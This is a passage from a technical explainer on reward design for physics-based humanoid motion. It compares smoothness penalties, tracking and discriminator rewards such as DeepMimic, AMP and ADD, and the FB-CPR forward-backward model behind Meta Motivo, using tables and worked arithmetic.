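| Penalty on change in command only | 4.57 | 19.36 | 0.54 |
| Smoothness rewards | 1.72 | 7.32 | 0.30 |
| Gradient penalty | 1.76 | 8.42 | 0.26 |
| DeCap | 0.65 | 3.80 | 0.16 |

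The gradient penalty was about as good as smoothness rewards for the arms but worse for the legs, where the average change in command was 8.75 with the penalty and 5.92 with the rewards. This casts some doubt on Chen's claim that the penalty can replace smoothness rewards, although a different group ran the comparison and the result may depend on how they tuned each method. On the real robot, DeCap reduced changes in arm commands by a factor of 2.5 compared with policies trained with smoothness rewards.

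The smoothest arm motion may not be the most natural. Panchal and colleagues chose DeCap's limits by measuring an existing walking policy, and assumed that arm movement beyond a small amount was mostly oscillation. But an arm that swings 17° forward and 17° back once a second, as a walking person's might, reaches about 1.9 rad/s at the shoulder, which exceeds DeCap's limit of 1.5 rad/s. Keeping the arms still helps a robot carry a load, which was one of the intended uses. A designer who wants a human-looking walk would have to take the limits from recordings of people.

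### Natural gait without motion data

Some researchers hope that a sufficiently humanlike simulated body and a realistic penalty for effort could produce natural movement without any recordings of human motion. This is plausible because people walking at a comfortable pace use close to the least energy they can for the distance. If a simulated body had the same strengths as a human body and used energy as a human body does, the gait that used the least energy might be a human one.

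Jiang's group used a muscle simulator to learn which torques a person can produce and how much metabolic energy they use, given each joint's angle and speed. A designer can then apply the torque limits and energy estimates in a simulation with ordinary joint motors. The researchers report motions comparable in realism to those of full muscle models, with much less computation. A metabolic energy penalty can also penalise holding a crouch, which a power penalty doesn't, because mechanical power is zero when the joints are still.

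Muscles also rule out some of the faults that penalties try to suppress. In the model that Zuo, He and colleagues (2023) present in *Self Model for Embodied Intelligence*, each muscle produces a force of

f = f_max [F_l(l) · F_v(v) · act + F_p(l)],

where f_max is its greatest force at a constant length and act is its activation. F_l and F_v describe how the active force depends on the muscle's length l and velocity v, and F_p is the passive force of a stretched muscle. The activation also lags behind the command, with basic time constants of 10 milliseconds for switching on and 40 for switching off. A policy therefore can't switch a joint instantly between full strength in both directions, and a muscle that is already shortening quickly has less force to give.

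But simulating muscles did not by itself produce natural motion. The model has 90 body segments, 206 joints and 700 muscle units, and when Zuo and colleagues rewarded it only for forward velocity, it earned a high reward with a gait they call very unnatural. They then rewarded it for matching the joint angles and velocities in motion-capture recordings. Even with the recordings, they had to hold most of the torso joints in place and have the policy control muscles in groups, because the body kept collapsing under earlier algorithms.

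This is strong evidence against relying on anatomy alone, but weaker evidence against combining anatomy with effort penalties, because the reward that produced the unnatural gait was based on velocity. The same paper cites earlier work that used reward shaping (extra hand-written reward terms) to obtain natural walking in muscle models of the legs. However, leg models avoid much of the problem because they have no arms to flail and far fewer muscles to coordinate.

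An energy penalty had minimal effect in the experiments on getting up from the floor, which points to a further difficulty. Even if a natural movement takes the least effort, training has to find it, and a large penalty can prevent that, as it did in some of Seyde's tests. Human recordings help because they give the policy examples of good solutions. Even the natural-looking muscle-driven motion in Peng and van de Panne's comparison came from policies trained to imitate a reference motion.

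This evidence suggests that effort penalties are most likely to produce natural motion in steady walking, where saving energy explains much of how people move. They are less promising for a controller with a repertoire as wide as Meta Motivo's. Its training data include greeting people and dancing, and people don't dance to save energy. If a reward only requires the humanoid to keep one hand above a certain height, an effort penalty might lead it to the way that takes the least effort, but people raise a hand in many ways that take more.

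## Rewarding resemblance to recorded human motion

Motion capture data contains information about how people usually choose to move, which penalties on effort and jitter lack. Designers commonly add this information to a task's reward in one of two ways. The first is a tracking reward, which compares the humanoid with one recording, moment by moment. The second uses a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the policy's states from recorded human ones, whose output rewards the policy for moving like the recordings in general.

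### Tracking a recorded clip

The best-known tracking reward comes from *DeepMimic*, in which Peng and colleagues trained a humanoid on 24 skills, from walking to backflips, with a separate policy for each. When the humanoid also has a task, the reward at each step is

r = 0.7 × imitation + 0.3 × task.

The imitation part is a weighted sum of four terms of the form exp(−k × squared error), with the errors summed over the joints or limbs:

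| What the term compares | Weight | k | Example error | Score of the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 0.65 | 2 | One joint off by 0.5 rad | 0.61 |
| Joint velocities | 0.10 | 0.1 | One joint off by 2 rad/s | 0.67 |
| Positions of hands and feet | 0.15 | 40 | One hand off by 10 cm | 0.67 |
| Centre of mass | 0.10 | 10 | Off by 10 cm | 0.90 |

The curve is flat near zero, so a single joint 5° off lowers the angle term by only 1.5%. This leaves the policy room to adapt the motion to the task. A joint 59° off, like the hip in Bora's project whose error was hidden by averaging, lowers the term by 88%.

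Each training episode begins at a random moment in the clip, with the humanoid in the recorded pose. At each step, the policy receives the state, the goal of the task and a number between 0 and 1 that indicates the current position in the clip. It outputs target angles, the PD controllers apply torques for a thirtieth of a second, and the clip advances by the same amount. The program then compares the humanoid with the new frame and calculates the reward. After a batch of steps, the algorithm updates the policy. If the torso or head touches the ground, the episode ends early.

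The starting poses and the rule about falls were both essential for acrobatics. The backflip policy scored 0.79 out of 1 with both, but only 0.38 without the rule about falls. A character trained without that rule may fall over and mime the motion on the ground. With the rule but a fixed starting pose, the policy still scored 0.73, but the character made a small backward hop and stayed upright instead of flipping. A high tracking score therefore doesn't prove that the policy performs the skill.

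Peng and colleagues also measured what the imitation and task terms contribute, with 100 trials per policy:

| Task | Both terms | Imitation only | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a target with a spinning kick | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Hitting a target with a thrown ball | 75% | 5% | 93% |

Trained without a recording, the second policy ran at the target with the ball in its hand. This satisfied the written reward, and requiring a recognisable pitch lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points. For the kick, the recording raised the success rate from 55% to 99%. The task-only policy could have made the same kick but did not find it, so here the recording helped the search for a successful movement as well as the style.

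### Scoring motion with a discriminator

A tracking reward requires the policy to match the timing of a clip, and the clip must roughly suit the task. Merel and colleagues avoided both requirements by training a discriminator to estimate the probability D that a state comes from a human recording. The policy's reward is −log(1 − D), which rises from 0.11 when D is 0.1 to 2.3 when D is 0.9. The discriminator's input doesn't include motor commands, so motion capture can supply the human examples.

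The discriminator's inputs strongly affect the quality of the motion. When Merel's group gave it joint angles, the humanoid's arms moved jerkily, perhaps because small errors add up along the chain of joints from torso to hand. The motion improved greatly when they replaced the angles with the body's velocity and rotation, and the positions of the hands, feet and head relative to the pelvis.

*AMP* (2021) made this approach popular under the name adversarial motion priors. Its discriminator scores pairs of successive states, so it can detect unnatural speed as well as unnatural poses. One round of training goes like this:

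1. The policy acts in the simulator, and the program stores each pair of successive states.
2. The discriminator gives each pair a score D. The style reward is max(0, 1 − (D − 1)²/4), which is 1 for a score of 1, 0.75 for a score of 0, and 0 for a score of −1 or less.
3. The program adds half the style reward to half the task reward, and the learning algorithm updates the policy.
4. The discriminator trains on pairs from the policy and from the recordings. Its loss is the average of (D − 1)² over human pairs plus the average of (D + 1)² over the policy's pairs, so it learns to score human motion near 1 and the policy's near −1. A gradient penalty stops the score from changing too sharply around the human data.

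Because the discriminator keeps learning, the same movement can earn less style reward later in training than it did at the start. A falling style reward therefore doesn't necessarily mean the motion is getting worse.

### How the weight trades return against resemblance

Suppose that a change in behaviour raises the task reward by an amount A and lowers the style reward by B. If the style weight is w and the task weight is 1 − w, the change pays off when

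(1 − w)A > wB.

If the task and style rewards have equal weights, a policy can increase its total reward by moving less naturally whenever the task reward it gains exceeds the style reward it loses. With *DeepMimic*'s weights, the gain must be at least 2.3 times the loss.

A style reward can also counteract the haste that comes from discounting. In the earlier example, a lunge reaches a rewarding pose at step 30 and a careful movement reaches it at step 45. With Meta Motivo's discount factor, the lunge gains 7.1 in discounted task reward by arriving early, but a full style reward over the first 30 steps is worth 22.7. If the two rewards are weighted equally, a careful movement that earns the full style reward beats any lunge whose style score is below about 0.69. With *DeepMimic*'s weights, the threshold rises to 0.87.

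The weights mean little without the size of the terms they multiply. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined AMP with hand-written rewards on a robot consisting of a pair of legs. For walking, they multiplied the style reward by 0.3 and then by a weight of 0.2, so it adds at most 0.06 per step. Their term for matching the commanded speed has a weight of 5 and is multiplied by 0.8, so it could add up to 4 per step and make the style reward almost irrelevant. However, training code often multiplies hand-written terms by the length of a time step, which here would reduce the 4 to 0.08. The only reliable way to compare the terms' actual sizes is to log the average contribution of each.

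The best measurements of the trade-off come from a walking robot 1.65 m tall. In *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used about 16 minutes of recorded walking to train a generator, a network that predicts the robot's next pose from its current one. A second network steers the generator towards the commanded velocity. They then froze both networks and rewarded the policy for staying close to the generated motion. The table compares this method with AMP. A lower distance means the robot's joint angles are distributed more like those in the human recordings, and a higher speed score means the robot follows the commanded velocity more closely.

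| Training reward | Distance from human motion | Speed score |
|---|---|---|
| Existing walking reward | 3.12 | 2.59 |
| The same reward with AMP | 2.09 | 2.30 |
| The researchers' own reward, no generator | 2.74 | 2.48 |
| The same reward with the generator | 0.93 | 2.45 |

AMP reduced the distance by a third and the speed score by 11%, while the generator reduced the distance by two thirds and the speed score by only 1%. This is probably because the generated motion already moves at the commanded speed, so imitating it rarely conflicts with doing the task. The comparison covers only walking at up to 1.5 m/s, for which suitable recordings are easy to make.

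*AMOR* (2025), from Disney Research, describes a policy that takes the reward weights as an input, so a designer can adjust them without retraining.

### A discriminator satisfied by a few motions

Since the discriminator scores each short piece of motion separately, a policy that repeats one recorded movement can earn as much style reward as one that uses the whole collection. Researchers call this mode collapse. In *AMP*, a policy trained to imitate a front flip learned to shuffle instead. Merel's group rewarded a humanoid for human-like motion and, to a small extent, for having its head at standing height. In some training runs it repeatedly got up and fell, presumably because each attempt earned more style reward.

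A policy that imitates only part of its data usually earns a high style reward but shows little variety in its motion. To detect this, a designer can record which clip the humanoid matches best at each step, as Peng and colleagues did for a policy with five walking and turning clips. If the humanoid matches the same clip regardless of the command, the discriminator isn't getting it to imitate the others.

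One remedy is a more precise discriminator. *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* (Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues, 2025) returns to tracking a clip frame by frame, but replaces the hand-set weights of the tracking reward with a discriminator. The method, ADD, gives the discriminator a list of the differences between the humanoid and the current frame. The only positive example is a list of zeros, meaning a perfect match. As the policy masters the easy parts of a motion, the discriminator puts more weight on the remaining errors. The gradient penalty is crucial because without it the discriminator could reject everything except an exact match, leaving the policy with no signal about which errors are smaller.

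The average position errors, in metres, were:

| Motion | AMP | *DeepMimic* reward | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.132 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Running | 0.163 | 0.013 | 0.165 |
| Backflip | 0.267 | 0.111 | 0.062 |
| Vaulting over obstacles | 0.214 | 0.223 | 0.030 |
| Sideways flip | 0.387 | 0.138 | 0.145 |

AMP's errors are large partly because it isn't trained to match the timing of a clip. The vaulting policy trained with the *DeepMimic* reward tripped and then ran on the spot. ADD's large error for running comes mainly from failing to match the body's position on the ground. Its joint velocities were closer to the recording than those of the *DeepMimic* policy, so the error is a poor measure of how natural the run looked. But a viewer would notice that ADD stood still instead of doing the sideways flip, and that on a roll it lay down and got up again.

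With an added steering task, ADD had the lowest errors in both position and speed. For walking, its speed error was 0.27 m/s, compared with 0.37 for AMP and 0.41 for the *DeepMimic* reward. The other two methods used equal weights for style and task, and the paper reports no other weights, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

### A style term that overrides the task

Human data can also keep a policy from doing its task well. In a steering task from *AMP*, a policy trained with varied locomotion recordings achieved a task return of 0.90, while one trained only with walking recordings achieved 0.46. The second policy probably couldn't reach the higher speeds without moving in ways that its discriminator would reject. A task reward that levels off early while the style reward stays high suggests this problem. Adding recordings that cover the missing speeds is a better remedy than lowering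 the style weight, which also weakens the constraint on the rest of the policy's motion.

Wu and colleagues used the AMP prior for walking, goose-stepping and climbing stairs, but not for running or jumping, where they had few suitable recordings and expected it to interfere. The estimated success rates with AMP were 95% for walking, 97% for goose-stepping and 85% for climbing stairs. Without it, they were 96% for running and 83% for jumping. The researchers say that this selective use outperforms using AMP for all five gaits, but they give no figures for a policy that did so. Their main comparison is between goose-stepping with AMP and jumping without it, so it can't separate the effect of AMP from the difference between the gaits. Each gait also had its own hand-written reference for the joint angles, so even without AMP, running and jumping were not trained on a task reward alone.

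### A reference the body cannot perform

Sometimes the robot cannot reproduce the recorded or animated motion. Bora wrote a reference motion for a simulated robot to lift one leg. The motion respected every joint limit, but in the lifted pose the centre of mass was 0.21 m to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot holding that pose would fall over.

Bora made seven changes to the rewards, starting states and exploration. Each improved the quantity it targeted, but none produced a policy that stood on one leg once the exploration noise was off. The reference motion wasn't possible, and adding reward terms could only change which possible motion counted as closest to it. Because falling carried a large penalty, the best available behaviour was the closest motion that avoided falling, and that motion kept both feet on the ground.

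Bora corrected this by leaning the body over the supporting foot. Each degree of sideways roll in the supporting leg moved the centre of mass by about 0.0095 m, so removing the whole 0.21 m offset would take about 22°. Bora used 20°, which was within the joint's 27° limit and left an offset of 0.02 m. Bora also turned the ankle the opposite way to keep the sole flat.

Even then, a policy that had to discover the lean from the reward rolled the leg by only 1–3° instead of 20°. Bora therefore added the reference directly to the joint targets:

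target = default pose + 0.5 × action + reference offset.

With every action set to zero, the robot followed the reference and the foot stayed clear of the ground for the whole motion. The case therefore supports feeding the repaired reference to the controller instead of relying on the reward alone to make the robot follow it.

Checking that the centre of mass stays over the foot takes minutes and is worth doing before any training, at least for slow movements on one foot. In a run or a leap, the centre of mass can pass outside the foot without causing a fall. Motion capture is less likely to fail the check than a hand-written motion, because a real person kept their balance while performing it. Motion capture can also be used on a very different body. Peng and colleagues copied joint rotations from their 45 kg humanoid to a 170 kg model of Atlas, and the retrained policy scored 0.85 for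 running, compared with 0.95 on the original body. But when they trained Atlas to climb stairs with a clip of walking on flat ground, its gait was awkward, and they suspected the clip didn't suit the task.

If the humanoid cannot perform a reference motion, the error during training stays at the same joint and the same moment of the motion, even after several unrelated changes to the reward. The humanoid's feet may also touch the ground in a different order from the feet in the reference.

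### A new training run for every task

All of these methods produce a policy for a particular task or set of clips. Peng and colleagues often needed several days to train each skill. In *AMP*, training took 30–140 hours per policy, and each new policy needed a newly trained discriminator. Faster simulators have shortened training. On a single modern graphics processor, a policy for one clip took about 6.5 hours to train with the *DeepMimic* reward, 9 with ADD and 12 with AMP. Training policies for fifty tasks at 12 hours each would still take 25 days, not counting repeat runs to adjust the weights.

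Merel's group reduced the training needed for each task by training a controller on recorded skills and reusing it, but they still had to train a second controller for each new task to direct the first. Meta Motivo uses the human data in training before anyone specifies a task, with a discriminator that also receives the latent vector, so a new reward doesn't require a new training run.

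## Pre-training a policy that is regularised towards human motion

Meta Motivo is trained with FB-CPR (forward-backward representations with conditional policy regularisation). The forward-backward part lets one policy serve many rewards, and the regularisation pulls the policy's behaviour towards recorded human motion. After pre-training, handling a new reward takes about ten seconds of calculation. Tirinzoni and colleagues report seven seconds to score a set of stored states and three to turn the scores into a latent vector.

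### Predicting where a policy will go

TD3 estimates the return for only one reward function, so a new reward function requires new training. A policy's return depends on which states it will visit and on the reward in each of them, and only the rewards change with the task. A forward-backward model therefore learns to predict which states a policy will visit.

The prediction is called a successor measure. For a policy that takes action a in state s, it gives each possible later state s′ the weight

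M(s′) = Pr(s₁ = s′) + γ Pr(s₂ = s′) + γ² Pr(s₃ = s′) + …,

where s₁ is the state one step later, s₂ the state after that, and so on. M(s′) is the number of steps the policy can expect to spend in s′, with later steps counting less. (A body's states vary continuously, so the exact definition uses regions of states instead of single ones.) With Meta Motivo's discount factor of 0.98, the weights add up to 50.

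Suppose a humanoid walks for one second and then stands still forever. Its successor measure M puts 22.7 on walking and 27.3 on standing. A reward of 1 for standing and 0 for walking gives a discounted return of 27.3, and swapping the rewards gives 22.7. In general, the return is the sum of M(s′)r(s′) over all states s′, so M can be used to evaluate the policy on any reward that depends on the state, without running the policy again.

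### One network for many rewards

A humanoid has far too many possible states for a table of M, so FB-CPR approximates it with two networks. The backward network B turns a state into 256 numbers. The forward network F turns the current state, the action and the latent vector z into another 256. Together they give

M(s′) ≈ (F(s, a, z) · B(s′)) ρ(s′).

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and ρ(s′) is the share of s′ among the states stored during training. Substituting this into the formula for the return gives

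return ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r is the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the stored states.

F comes out of the sum because it does not depend on s′. All the information about the reward is now in z_r, which takes only an average to compute.

The policy also receives z as an input, and training pushes it towards the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. The vector z is therefore both a summary of a reward and an instruction to the policy. Training on a random z amounts to practising a random reward. *I-BFM* (2026), which describes a later model of this family, writes out the reward that a given z stands for. When the 256 outputs of B are uncorrelated and equally large on average, it is simply

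r_z(s) = B(s) · z.

Tirinzoni and colleagues include a training term that pushes B towards this condition.

F and B learn from a consistency rule, much as TD3's return estimate does. The visits that follow an action consist of the next state plus γ times the visits that follow from there. For any stored state s⁺, this means

F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) ≈ Pr(s⁺ | s, a)/ρ(s⁺) + γ F(s′, a′, z) · B(s⁺),

where s′ is now the next state and a′ the policy's next action. Training adjusts F and B to reduce the mismatch between the two sides. No task reward appears in the rule, which is why this training can happen before there are any tasks.

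### An invented example with four states

In a simplified example, a humanoid has only four states and B has only two outputs. The first output is 1 when the body is upright and −1 when it is on the ground. The second is 1 when the body is moving and −1 when it is still. Each state makes up a quarter of the stored experience.

| State | B |
|---|---|
| Standing | (1, −1) |
| Walking | (1, 1) |
| Lying | (−1, −1) |
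| Rolling | (−1, 1) |

The z for a reward is the average, over the four states, of each state's B multiplied by its reward. A reward of 1 for walking and 0 for everything else gives z = (0.25, 0.25). The last four columns below show B · z, the reward that the policy maximises when it receives that z.

| Reward of 1 for | z | Standing | Walking | Lying | Rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | (0.25, 0.25) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
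| Being upright | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Moving | (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The best states are correct in every row, but the scores differ from the original rewards because two numbers can't represent all the detail. In the first row, lying scores worse than standing, although the written reward is the same for both.

The reward for moving has the same flaw as Meta Motivo's "run" reward, since walking and rolling score equally. Adding the reward for being upright fixes this, because the two vectors add up to (0.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as the vector for walking. Only the direction matters, because multiplying a reward by a constant doesn't change which behaviour is best, and FB-CPR rescales every z to the same length.

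### Why the forward-backward part is not enough

If B had unlimited outputs and the stored states covered everything the body could do, the method could learn the optimal policy for every reward. That would bring back the original problem, because the policy for the "run" reward would use whichever gait scored best, however strange.

With 256 outputs, the problem is instead that training does little to favour one set of policies over another, as Tirinzoni and colleagues point out. It tends to collapse to a few policies that do badly on useful tasks, as they found with a two-legged walker. The compression also loses parts of some rewards. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a reward has nothing in common with the features the model has learned, so the resulting z is zero and carries no information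 about the task.

Human recordings help with both difficulties because they show which of the possible policies the model should be able to represent.

### Pulling the policy towards recorded motion

A recording contains no latent vector, so FB-CPR assigns it the average of B over its states. The calculation for a reward is similar but uses high-scoring states instead of recorded ones. In the example, a clip of walking gets (1, 1), the same direction as the reward for walking. A clip that is half standing and half walking gets (1, 0), the same direction as the reward for being upright. Clips and rewards therefore share one set of latent vectors, and what the policy learns from a clip carries over to rewards with a similar z. In practice, the algorithm encodes segments of eight states, about a quarter of a second, instead of whole recordings.

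A discriminator then receives a state and a latent vector z, and estimates the probability D that the pair came from the recordings rather than the policy. Including z means the discriminator can reject even a human posture, such as a crouch, if z encodes a walking clip. This counteracts the mode collapse seen with single-task discriminators.

The discriminator's output becomes a reward through the log-ratio

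log(D/(1 − D)).

It is 2.2 when D is 0.9, 0 when D is 0.5, and −2.2 when D is 0.1. If the discriminator is as good as it can be, this equals the logarithm of how much more common the pair is in the recordings than in the policy's own behaviour. A further network, Q, estimates the discounted sum of these rewards, and the policy is trained to minimise

−(F(s, a, z) · z + αQ(s, a, z)).

The first term favours the task that z represents, and the second favours states like those in the matching recordings. The discriminator takes a single state as input, whereas *AMP* used pairs of states. But the state includes the velocities of every body part, so the discriminator can still detect unnatural speed.

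Tirinzoni and colleagues set α to only 0.01, but the Q term can still have a large effect because the code also multiplies it by the average size of F · z, and Q adds up the log-ratio over many steps. A policy that matches the recordings perfectly has D = 0.5 and Q = 0. One that stays at D = 0.1 has a Q of about −110, which lowers its total by 1.1 times the average size of F · z. In the invented example, walking and rolling each have an F · z of 25 under the reward for moving. If walking matches the recordings and rolling has D = 0.1, the tie is broken because their totals are 25 and −2.5.

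The same arithmetic can be used to estimate roughly how well the regulariser counteracts haste. In the earlier example, the lunge gained 35% in discounted return by arriving half a second sooner. If F · z is of typical size for this task, the regulariser outweighs that gain only when D stays below about 0.17 throughout the lunge. It would therefore deter a violent movement but not a mildly hurried one.

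The regularisation towards human motion is also weaker for some latent vectors. A fifth of the vectors used in training are random and may not resemble any clip. A perfect discriminator would give D close to 0 for every state paired with a vector unlike any clip, so the policy's penalty would be the same whatever it did. In practice, a gradient penalty keeps the discriminator's output smooth, so the discriminator probably generalises from the nearest clips. How natural the motion is for an unusual z depends on how well the discriminator generalises.

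### The training run

Training uses the AMASS recordings and repeats the following round 60,000 times, for 30 million simulated steps in total:

1. Choose latent vectors. About 60% encode segments of recordings, 20% are the B of a single stored state, which teaches the policy to reach target poses, and 20% are random.
2. Run the policy in 50 copies of the simulator, for ten steps in each, and store the results. Each copy gets a new latent vector every 150 steps, or five seconds.
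3. Update the discriminator on recorded states and on the policy's states.
4. Update F and B with the consistency rule, and Q with the discriminator's log-ratio.
5. Update the policy with the combined objective. Each round performs 50 updates of every network.

The recordings vary greatly in difficulty, and sampling them evenly would devote most of the practice to easy ones. Every million steps, the program therefore measures how closely the policy can follow each recording and sorts the recordings into bins by error. Each occupied bin then has the same chance of supplying a starting pose, so a handful of badly tracked motions can get as much practice as thousands of well-tracked ones.

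Tirinzoni and colleagues also tested whether a policy could learn from stored data alone, without practising in the simulator. They trained a forward-backward model on all 30 million steps from a finished FB-CPR run, using the same number of updates. It did substantially worse than FB-CPR, even though the data came from a successful run. A policy that learns only from stored data can't test its value estimates by acting on them, so errors in those estimates go uncorrected.

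### What a reward can and cannot control

To perform a new task, the program draws 100,000 stored states, calculates the reward r for each and averages B over them. The published version weights each state by r·exp(10r) instead of r, so a state with a reward of 1 counts three times as much as one with 0.9, and about 300 times as much as one with 0.5. Tirinzoni and colleagues found that this worked better than standard regression, probably because the stored behaviour is so varied.

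Human data can also influence the result through the choice of states. Storage holds only the latest 5 million steps, so by the end of training it contains the behaviour of policies that have been regularised for a long time. When the program searches for states with one hand above a certain height, most of those it finds probably show a fairly human way of raising a hand. But if hardly any stored state earns the reward, there is little data from which to infer z, which may partly explain why the model could not do a handstand.

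As mentioned in the discussion of effort penalties, a penalty on large commands has no influence on z because B takes only states as input. Joint velocities are part of the state, so a reward that penalises fast joints will still affect z. The discriminator doesn't receive commands either. If a policy switches a joint's target rapidly between extremes and the limb's inertia smooths out the result, the switching has no direct effect on z or on the discriminator's output.

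One possible solution is to add the last command to B's input, but B also has to encode the recordings, and motion capture contains no commands. The designer would have to estimate them, for example by training a policy to track each recording and saving the commands it issues. Tirinzoni and colleagues did this to create data for other methods, so it is feasible, but it adds a large amount of training.

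The same limit applies to rewards that involve the surroundings. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) describes it for a controller based on *BFM-Zero* (2025), which adapts FB-CPR to a physical robot. That controller's B receives only the robot's own joints and body parts, so a reward for moving a cube or opening a door, or one based on contact forces, can't be expressed directly. *I-BFM* adds object motion and contact states to the model so that rewards can depend on them.

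### Which parts of the method matter

When Tirinzoni and colleagues removed F · z from the policy's objective, leaving only the discriminator's term, the policy performed worse both on reward tasks and at tracking recordings. The forward-backward part therefore not only supplies codes for the clips but also improves the policy through its value estimate, even when the task is only to reproduce a recording.

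Removing z from the discriminator's input had a narrower effect. The policy tracked recordings less well but did about equally well on reward tasks. Without z, the discriminator can check only whether the policy's states look human in general, which is weak evidence that it performed the right clip. That weaker check seems to be enough for reward tasks, at least when performance is measured by return. These experiments measured only return and tracking, so they can't show whether including z also makes motion on reward tasks look more natural.

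Larger networks made better use of the data. The researchers combined three network sizes with five amounts of motion data, from 6.25% to 100% of the collection, and the larger models gained more from the larger datasets. Their biggest model, with 288 million parameters, also used a deeper design with shortcut connections between layers:

| Measure | 25 million parameters | 288 million parameters |
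|---|---|---|
| Average return on reward tasks | 152 | 180 |
| Target poses reached | 48% | 66% |
| Unseen recordings tracked | 83% | 84% |
| Distance from unseen recordings (lower is better) | 1.39 | 1.13 |

The larger model tracked about the same share of recordings from beginning to end, but it reproduced them more faithfully. The distance between its motions and the recorded ones, which compares poses without requiring them to happen at exactly the same time, fell by almost a fifth.

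The method works worst where it has few relevant recordings to learn from. The smaller model reached a standing pose with arms outstretched in every test, but never came close enough to any lying or sitting pose to count as a success. Policies trained only for those poses reached them, so the body was capable of them. Tirinzoni and colleagues say that the method struggles with tasks far from the motion-capture data, including movement on the ground, and sometimes produces unnatural motion, particularly when falling or standing. Every training episode that begins with a fall starts in a randomly generated position, and people rarely fall during motion capture, so the discriminator has few recorded falls for comparison.

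### ASE and CALM

Two earlier methods also use a discriminator to train one policy with many latent vectors. In ASE (adversarial skill embeddings), the discriminator receives only the state. A separate network learns features of the states, and the policy gets extra reward when those features agree with the latent vector z. Different vectors therefore lead to different behaviours, but ASE doesn't link a particular vector to a particular recorded clip. CALM (conditional adversarial latent models) does so by training an encoder to turn clips into latent vectors, and its discriminator receives the vector as well as the state.

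Tirinzoni and colleagues wrote their own versions of both so that all three methods used the same learning algorithm, data and number of steps:

| Measure | FB-CPR | ASE | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on reward tasks | 152 | 106 | Not tested |
| Target poses reached | 48% | 22% | 4% |
| Unseen recordings tracked | 83% | 40% | 73% |

CALM's results suggest that encoding clips is enough for fairly good tracking but gives the latent vectors little meaning beyond the clips. A single target pose is a very different input from a moving clip, and the encoder never learned to treat the two alike. In FB-CPR, the same B encodes poses, clips and rewards. ASE can infer a vector from a reward with the same averaging method, and it outscored FB-CPR on a few tasks. It scored 256 with both hands held high, where FB-CPR scored 200, but only 12 with both hands at medium height, where FB-CPR averaged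 87.

The comparison may be unfair to ASE and CALM. Both were originally trained with a different learning algorithm, and ASE was designed to have a second policy choose the latent vectors for each task. A designer with time to train that second policy may get much better results than those in the table.

### Letting a second policy command the latent vector

That two-level arrangement is common in character animation. Researchers freeze a controller that has learned to track recordings, then train a small policy on each new task's reward. The small policy outputs latent vectors, which the frozen controller turns into target joint angles. The latent space, the set of all such vectors, becomes the control space. Researchers hope that every latent vector leads to human-like motion, so that maximising the task reward cannot make the motion unnatural.

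Zhang, Gong and colleagues found in *Progressively Learning Heterogeneous Skills in a Unified Latent Space* (2026) that this hope is only partly justified. Their system, HetSkills, learned from AMASS and, like Meta Motivo, controls an SMPL humanoid with 69 joint commands. It has one latent vector for the arms and another for the rest of the body. For a new task, such as kicking over a target, the designer supplies several written descriptions of suitable movements. A frozen model turns each description into latent vectors, a small network mixes these vectors according to the situation, and a second small network adds a correction. The task reward trains only the two small networks.

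Even with everything else frozen, training on the task reward alone pushed the latent vectors outside the range that the controller knew from human motion. The movement became jittery and less natural. Zhang and colleagues added two penalties to prevent this. One is zero until a number in the latent vector exceeds a set bound, then grows with the square of the excess:

max(|z| − z_bound, 0)².

The other is ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖², the squared change in the latent vector from one step to the next. The task reward also retains a small penalty for mechanical power.

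The familiar penalties for large and abrupt commands apply here to the latent vector instead of the joints. Freezing the controller does not limit the commands a policy can send it. The controller is a neural network, so it produces an output for any latent vector, including those absent from its training data, and a policy that can change the vector 30 times a second can combine movements in ways no person ever has.

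Meta Motivo avoids both problems on reward tasks because its latent vector z has a fixed length and stays the same for the whole task. This makes the policy less flexible, since a constant z works for running or holding a pose but not for a task with several stages, such as picking up a box and then carrying it.

*Imagine2Real* (2026), on humanoids that handle objects, is more favourable to latent commands. It credits a pre-trained latent space with keeping gaits natural even when the policy has only a few points on the body to follow. The two findings are compatible because following these points specifies roughly where the robot should go at each moment, so the policy has less to gain from strange latent vectors than when it is rewarded for knocking something over.

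### Tuning the model for one task

A model used zero-shot, meaning without further training, often performs well short of what it can do. Sikchi and colleagues tested whether the released FB-CPR model already contained better behaviours than the ones its averaging method selected. They kept the policy's weights fixed and searched for a better z on each of 45 humanoid tasks.

The simpler method, LoLA, starts from the zero-shot vector. It draws five nearby vectors, runs the policy with each from the same starting state, and compares each return with the average of the other four. It then moves z towards the vectors that did better. Because the runs have to start from identical states, LoLA needs a simulator that can return to any saved state. A second method, ReLA, does not need such a simulator. It trains a small network to estimate the part of the return that F · z misses, and adjusts z to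 increase the corrected estimate.

Both methods raised the return on the humanoid tasks by 40–50%, and LoLA achieved most of its gain there within 20 episodes. The gain on simpler bodies was 10–30%. Sikchi and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may explain the difference. The averaging method chooses z as though the policy maximised only the task reward, but the discriminator also trained FB-CPR's policy to stay close to the recordings, so another z may suit the task better.

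Every method that adjusted all the policy's weights lost the pre-trained behaviour within a few steps and did not recover quickly. A search over z has far fewer ways to go wrong, because z has 256 numbers and the policy has millions of weights. Sikchi and colleagues mention that a regulariser might help when adjusting the weights, but they didn't test one.

The experiments on tuning z measured return and how far z moved, but not whether the motion still looked natural. It may have, because tuning can select only behaviours that the model learned under the regulariser. The vector also keeps a fixed length and stays constant during each run, so tuning it does not introduce the source of jitter that HetSkills had to remove. And because LoLA runs the policy and scores the result, a penalty on large commands can influence z if the return includes it.

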